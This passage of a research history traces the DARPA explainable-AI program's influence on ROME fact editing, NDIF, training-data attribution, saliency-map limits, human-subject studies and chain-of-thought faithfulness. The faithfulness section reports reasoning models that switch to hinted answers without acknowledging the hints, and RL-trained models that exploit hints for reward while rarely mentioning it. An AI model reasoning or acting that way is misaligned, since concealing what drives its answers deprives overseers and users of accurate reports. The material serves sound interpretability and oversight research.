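Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, followed up that suggestion. They first wanted to know where a language model stores a fact. In a model like GPT-2, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates:

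$$h_i^{(l)}=h_i^{(l-1)}+a_i^{(l)}+m_i^{(l)}$$

Here h is the hidden state of token i after layer l. The attention term a brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately.

Causal tracing finds the hidden states that matter for a fact:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which it should answer "Seattle", and record every hidden state.
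2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its original value. Then let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Do the same for every other token and layer, and average the results over many facts.

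If the probability is 0.80 in the original run, 0.10 with noise and 0.45 after the researchers restore one state, the noise has a total effect of 0.70 and the restored state has an indirect effect of 0.35.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model has processed its full name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

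They tested the role of the MLPs by restoring a state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that these states matter because the MLPs process them. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way had no comparable effect.

### Editing a fact with ROME

If an MLP stores facts as keys and values, a rank-one edit should be able to change a single fact. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), computes a key for "Space Needle" by averaging the MLP's internal activations over texts that end with that name. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while preserving the model's general representation of the Space Needle. Finally, it inserts the key and value using Bau's 2020 formula.

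The researchers tested ROME on false statements that the model had considered unlikely. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer, how often it did so with a reworded prompt, and how often it still preferred the correct answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | New answer | New answer, reworded prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
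| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limits on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to edit models | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The other methods either learned little more than the exact wording of the new fact or spread the change to unrelated subjects. After ROME edited the model to treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a doctor, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in the same field as before. The vaccine claim also shows a risk of editing, since the model made up new falsehoods to fit the first one. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text more consistent with the inserted facts than text from the limited form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

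The paper is a product of the program, although it appeared in February 2022, after the program ended. It acknowledges the same XAI contract as the group's PNAS study of units, and it thanks Bill Ferguson, lead author of the BBN team's retrospective, among the people whose discussions, financial support and encouragement made the project possible.

### Later doubts about where facts are stored

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation of causal tracing, partly because edits to the middle layers generalized best. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts and found that the layer where causal tracing located a fact gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. They could change a fact by editing a layer where tracing did not place it. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can override an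 answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

Causal tracing has the same weakness as masked photographs, because the added noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that replacing the subject with another real one, instead of adding noise, can change which parts of a model appear important.

Edits also fail to spread to facts that depend on them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and a sentence that names Seattle first and then its landmark require separate edits. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that edited models could usually repeat a new fact but often failed questions that combined it with another one. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not answer that its visitors need euros. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) offers one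 explanation, that an edit also distorts how the model represents other subjects.

ROME nevertheless clearly influenced later editing methods. The same paper lists MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET as building on ROME's finding about early and middle MLP layers. MEMIT, from Meng and Bau's group, changes many facts at once. Bau's group also applied ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

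### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Experiments like causal tracing need access to a model's hidden states, and running the largest models takes more computing power than most university groups have. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared service for running such experiments, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The paper's last author is Bau, who was by then at Northeastern University.

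Researchers write experiments with NNsight, a free software library. A few lines of code can, for example, set three neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, which makes the model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight turns the code into a graph that lists which activations to read and which to change. Researchers can then send this graph to NDIF, which runs it on a model that is already loaded and returns the requested results. Several researchers can use the same copy at once.

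Researchers needed such a service because much of their work used weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. NDIF can run models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, but it can't run commercial models whose makers keep the weights secret.

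The paper cites network dissection as an example of inspecting a network and ROME as an example of modifying one. Bau's authorship is a stronger link between NDIF and the program than these citations are. But NDIF is a general tool, and people use it for many experiments unrelated to either method.

### Tracing outputs to training data

Work on tracing a language model's output to its training data is much less closely connected to the program. The clearest descendant is the 2022 study in which two inventors of representer points criticized methods that use only a network's last layer. Their replacement for text models measured influence through the first layer, which represents individual words. It adapted TracIn, a Google method that adds up how much each training example changed the error on a test example during training. The replacement addressed the same question as representer points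 but did not use their formula.

The largest studies used other methods. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied Koh and Liang's influence functions, which predate representer points, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The main obstacle was the matrix H, which has a row and a column for every weight and is far too large to compute, so they used an approximation. In larger models, the most influential training passages tended to share the output's topic or reasoning, not just its words. But their influence fell to almost nothing when the key phrases were in reverse order, much as ROME's edits work in only one direction.

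In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google extended the gradient approach to a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of more than 160 billion tokens. Their method was better than ordinary text search at finding passages that influenced the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated a fact. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of training tokens for exact matches with a model's output. The search is fast enough for ordinary users, but it doesn't measure whether the matching text influenced the output.

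### Did mechanistic interpretability come from the program?

One could argue that the field owes the program very little, because it grew out of feature visualization and was developed mainly in industry laboratories. Much of the evidence supports this. The contribution notes in *Zoom In* date Olah's first attempts to understand neurons through their weights to 2018, and the essay's main debts are to Mordvintsev and to neuroscience. The funding also differs:

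| Work | Funders | Link to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and multimodal neurons | OpenAI | Citation of a paper from before the program |
| GPT-4's descriptions of neurons | OpenAI | None in its authorship or acknowledgements |
| Bricken and colleagues' sparse autoencoders | Anthropic | None found |
| MILAN | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Sony, DARPA's SAIL-ON program | Shared authors and reliance on program-funded studies |
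| Rewriting generative models | XAI, SAIL-ON, National Science Foundation | Program output |
| ROME | XAI, SAIL-ON, Open Philanthropy, Israel Science Foundation | Program output |
| NDIF | National Science Foundation | Shared author |
| Influence functions for large language models | Anthropic | None found |

SAIL-ON was a separate DARPA program on AI systems that must cope with unexpected changes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, supported ROME with an AI alignment grant.

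This account is convincing for Circuits and sparse autoencoders, but it leaves out ROME. ROME's formula for editing facts comes directly from a program-funded study of image generators, and the later editing methods build on ROME. The program therefore helped start research on editing facts stored in language models, although it had set out to help end users.

ROME also drew on work from outside the program. Its causal tracing method adapts causal mediation analysis, which Jesse Vig and colleagues had used in 2020 to find neurons involved in gender bias. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both that study and the ROME paper, and his funding came from outside DARPA. Other researchers had also described MLP layers in language models as key-value memories in 2021. The program's most distinctive contribution was to support Bau's group while it moved from switching units off to editing weights, though other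 funders shared the cost.

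## What lost ground after language models arrived, 2021–2026

ROME applied the MIT group's methods to language models, but most of the program's teams had worked on other things, such as heat maps for photographs, written justifications and agents that play games. By the mid-2020s, general-purpose models could answer a question about a photograph and give a reason without special training for that task. This made some of the program's techniques unnecessary but had little effect on others.

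### Heat maps spread, but their guarantees weakened

Saliency maps remained in use. For their 2025 review, *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad searched Google Scholar for papers containing both "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection". They found 1,070 from 2022, 1,910 from 2023, 3,680 from 2024 and 1,880 from the first five months of 2025. Many of these papers probably only mention both phrases, since the review also describes research on explaining object detectors as scarce. The counts are therefore better evidence of growing interest than of the amount of research. The review lists D-RISE among the notable methods.

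Some later work builds directly on the program's. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, explained detectors for two industrial settings, one where a person shares a workspace with a robot arm and one where an arm assembles battery kits. They kept D-RISE's similarity score but hid segments that follow the shapes in the image instead of random grid cells. This worked well as an alternative to D-RISE when they used fewer masks. They also adapted the deletion test to account for an object's location. Without this change, blacking out one battery while another stays in view would seem to have no effect, because the detector would still find a battery. They released their code, but the evidence comes from small datasets, and the shared-workspace dataset has only 96 images.

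Meanwhile, theorists found limits to what such explanations can show. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that score each input feature, as a saliency map scores each pixel. Its main result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Both methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of comparison inputs. They are also linear, so if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function.

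In a made-up example of the problem, two models estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, using only income in thousands of dollars. The comparison inputs are the five incomes in the table.

| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With one feature, completeness alone determines the score:

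$$\Phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

For an applicant who earns 40, income has a score of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under both models. But a raise would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, so a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with many features. If a type of model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, then for any feature score and any pattern of behavior close to the input, some model of that type has both. Someone who sees only the scores therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to a feature.

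This result concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked how well the scores predicted the effects of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, while a person reading a heat map usually cares about whole regions.

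The theorem doesn't cover RISE, I-GOS or iGOS++. Bilodeau and colleagues list all three among methods that do better in experiments, but add that nobody has worked out mathematically when such methods are reliable. They can guarantee a brute-force approach. If the model's output never changes faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs of the model would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a reaction to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms. RISE used at most 8,000 runs to map a whole photograph.

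A second limit concerns correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two equally accurate models predict salaries, and one relies mainly on age while the other relies on years of experience. If the ranking stays the same when one model replaces the other, it must be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked. This undermines general claims that experience matters more than age, but it is less of a problem for a heat map meant to explain only one trained network.

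Heat maps also did poorly against a much simpler aid. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed 139 people photographs with their correct labels and asked them to judge whether a classifier had labeled each one correctly, without showing them its answer. They saw either one of five kinds of heat map or the classifier's confidence in its top three answers.

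| What people saw | Correct judgments overall | When the classifier was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 42.2% |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

(The last Grad-CAM figure follows from the other two because the classifier was right in half the cases.) Grad-CAM mostly made people trust the classifiers' answers, SHAP made people suspicious of them, and neither helped much in telling right answers from wrong ones. The study used two old classifiers and drew many participants from one university, but its result agrees with SRI's experiments, where a direct warning about likely errors might have helped people more than error maps did.

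### Written justifications gave way to written reasoning

Berkeley's PJ-X needed a separate network trained to imitate tens of thousands of human-written explanations. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can produce an answer and a reason without a dataset of explanations collected for the task. This made most of PJ-X's specialized components unnecessary.

Training models specifically to explain their answers has shrunk to a specialty, but some researchers still do it. *ChartQA-X* (2025) trains one model to both answer questions about charts and explain its answers. The paper cites VQA-X and ACT-X, and traces explanations in words back to a 2016 paper by Hendricks and colleagues.

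Vision-language models have the same weakness as PJ-X, because their explanations can be fluent and plausible without being faithful. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, built an automatic test for this:

1. Ask the model a question about a photograph and record its answer and explanation.
2. Pick out the visible things that the explanation mentions, such as a salad that supposedly makes a meal healthy.
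3. Use an image generator to edit the photograph, for example by replacing the salad.
4. Check, with the help of a language model, whether the answer and explanation change as they should.

The test showed substantial gaps in faithfulness on 120 examples. Park and colleagues had no comparable test for PJ-X. The new test can be wrong, because the edit may change more than the salad or the language model may misjudge the result.

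An unfaithful explanation is especially risky for someone who can't check it against the image. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers blind people who use a vision-language model to learn what is in front of them. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may mislead them. The paper proposes scoring explanations on how well they match the image, partly because existing scores for text explanations were a poor guide to whether the model's answer was right.

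### How often written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. PJ-X produced its answer first, so its explanation could not have affected the answer. With chain-of-thought, the reasoning can influence the answer, much as commands could influence the car in Berkeley's advisable driver. But the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer.

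*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often this happens in 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with six kinds of hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint.

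This happened in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
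| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key lists this answer | 79.4% |

The sixth kind of hint put the wrong answer first in the list of choices. Young left it out of the comparison because it rarely changed an answer and added no text that the reasoning could mention.

Newer models acknowledged hints more often than older ones from the same company. DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.8% of the time, and the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. The number of parameters made little difference.

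These figures are much higher than those in an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Young attributes the difference for DeepSeek-R1 partly to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. For example, the hint about the stolen answer key told the model to use the information, which made it hard to ignore.

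The rate also depends on how researchers judge the reasoning, though less than it depends on the model. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, the same search backed up by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The results differed most for the professor hint, where the combined method gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. The tested models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often argued for the answer as if the professor's opinion had not mattered.

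An engineer with access to the reasoning traces could notice an influence that a user who reads only the final answer would miss. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Acknowledging a hint is also only one kind of faithfulness. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested another, whether answers depend on the written reasoning at all, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task. In 2025, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, which would make Young's measure too strict.

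Young's test closely resembles the hint-pixel experiment, in which Greydanus and colleagues planted a clue on an Atari screen and checked whether a saliency map revealed that the agent relied on it. However, Young's 46 references include neither that study nor Berkeley's work on explanations in words. Nothing here suggests that chain-of-thought research grew out of the program.

### Agents, circuits and custom displays

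Research on explainable reinforcement learning continued. Researchers published a survey of the field in 2025, and Kitware's package still includes the saliency method for Atari agents. But a different kind of agent now attracts the most attention. All 12 models that Young tested had undergone some reinforcement learning, so people who ask why a trained agent acts as it does are now often asking about a model that writes text.

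Language models also find shortcuts, as earlier agents did. According to Young, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in settings where exploiting a hint earned more reward. The models learned to exploit the hint, but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their reasoning. Oregon State's reward bars showed the numbers that an agent added up to choose its action. Written reasoning has no such direct connection to the choice, although it is far easier to read and doesn't require a reward with separate parts.

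Probabilistic circuits moved into uses that have little to do with explanation. Guy Van den Broeck's group at UCLA, which built Juice, applied them to compressing images and controlling language models. In 2023, Honghua Zhang and colleagues in that group used a circuit to make a language model include required words in its sentences. A language model picks one word at a time and can't easily calculate whether a sentence will end up containing "frisbee". A circuit can calculate that probability exactly under its own simpler model of text. The method multiplies the two:

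$$p(w\mid \text{text},\text{rule})\propto p_{\text{LM}}(w\mid\text{text})\cdot p_{\text{circuit}}(\text{rule}\mid\text{text},w)$$

Suppose a sentence begins "The dog", and the language model gives "sleeps" a probability of 0.6 and "catches" 0.4. If the circuit estimates that "frisbee" will follow with a probability of 0.1 after "sleeps" and 0.6 after "catches", the products are 0.06 and 0.24. The method chooses in proportion to these products, so it picks "catches" 80% of the time. Circuits were attractive for explanation because they give exact answers about missing information, and that property is useful here even though the circuit isn't used to explain anything.

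There is less evidence about interfaces built for one task, such as PARC's drone display. One proposed replacement is a language model that explains many kinds of systems to many kinds of users. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) suggests an agent that would choose among explanation techniques and put the results into words for data scientists, analysts or subject experts. It lists 112 questions that such users might ask. The agent would avoid the need to design a new display for each task, but a language model can describe a heat map incorrectly. The article is a proposal and does not show that users would make better decisions.

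### Few papers test explanations on people

DARPA's teams had to test their explanations on people, but most research on explainability involves no participants. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on the subject and searched their titles and abstracts for phrases that suggest tests with people. They read the 253 papers that matched and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had run such a test.

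The true share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user experiment" and "human evaluation", but its published terms don't include "user study", a very common name for this kind of test. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users, and a review of explainable reinforcement learning, in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing. Tests on people are uncommon by all of these counts, but the figure of less than 1% is the least reliable.

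Papers that do run such tests report results similar to the program's. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 of them. About half of the papers that compared explanations with no explanation, or with random ones, found that explanations increased trust. Explanations often made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they actually understood it. In one study, people rated their own understanding lower after they had to apply it. In another, explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts'.

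Two larger analyses looked at whether people do better work with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a follow-up analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data. Both papers report differences in standard deviations.

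| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002) |

The negative figures mean that adding a person to a strong AI system often made the results worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In the 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Because explanations made no significant difference, they recommended that researchers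 focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

The 2026 result weakens the case for that advice but doesn't overturn it. The analysis compares different experiments, so those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory for this reason. Explanations from generative AI may also help in a different way from heat maps. If a model lists the symptoms that support its diagnosis, a doctor can learn something about the patient that improves their work, even if the list doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

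### Why some lines declined and others did not

The end of the program does little on its own to explain why some methods lost ground. All the teams lost DARPA funding at about the same time, yet the use of heat maps grew while work on trained justifications declined. The loss probably mattered more for work that needed a sponsor to organize it, such as large experiments with people. These are expensive, and few researchers run them unless a sponsor asks for them, as DARPA did.

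The shift to language models best explains what happened to trained justifications, because language models could do the same job with less effort. It is also consistent with the survival of heat maps. Factories and drones still use object detectors, which don't write out their reasoning, and D-RISE still produces heat maps for them as it did in 2020.

Most explanations gave people little help in experiments, but weak results didn't always cause a method to lose ground. Heat maps had some of the weakest results and remained popular. Researchers in the field seldom test their methods on users, so they have few chances to find out that the methods don't help. Weak results probably had more influence on the researchers who ran the experiments, such as the Oregon State team, which turned from the content of explanations to the process of using them.

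Kitware's move from end users to military testers is one of several signs that the audience changed. Ding and colleagues, who work at Mercedes-Benz, designed their test to produce records for audits, and *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing unstable rankings to regulators. An auditor can run thousands of tests and doesn't need an explanation that a busy user can grasp at a glance, so methods that failed DARPA's original users may still be good enough for this work. The shift is only partial. Blind people who ask a vision-language model what is in front of them are end users in DARPA's sense, and they have less opportunity to check its explanations than the analysts DARPA had in mind.
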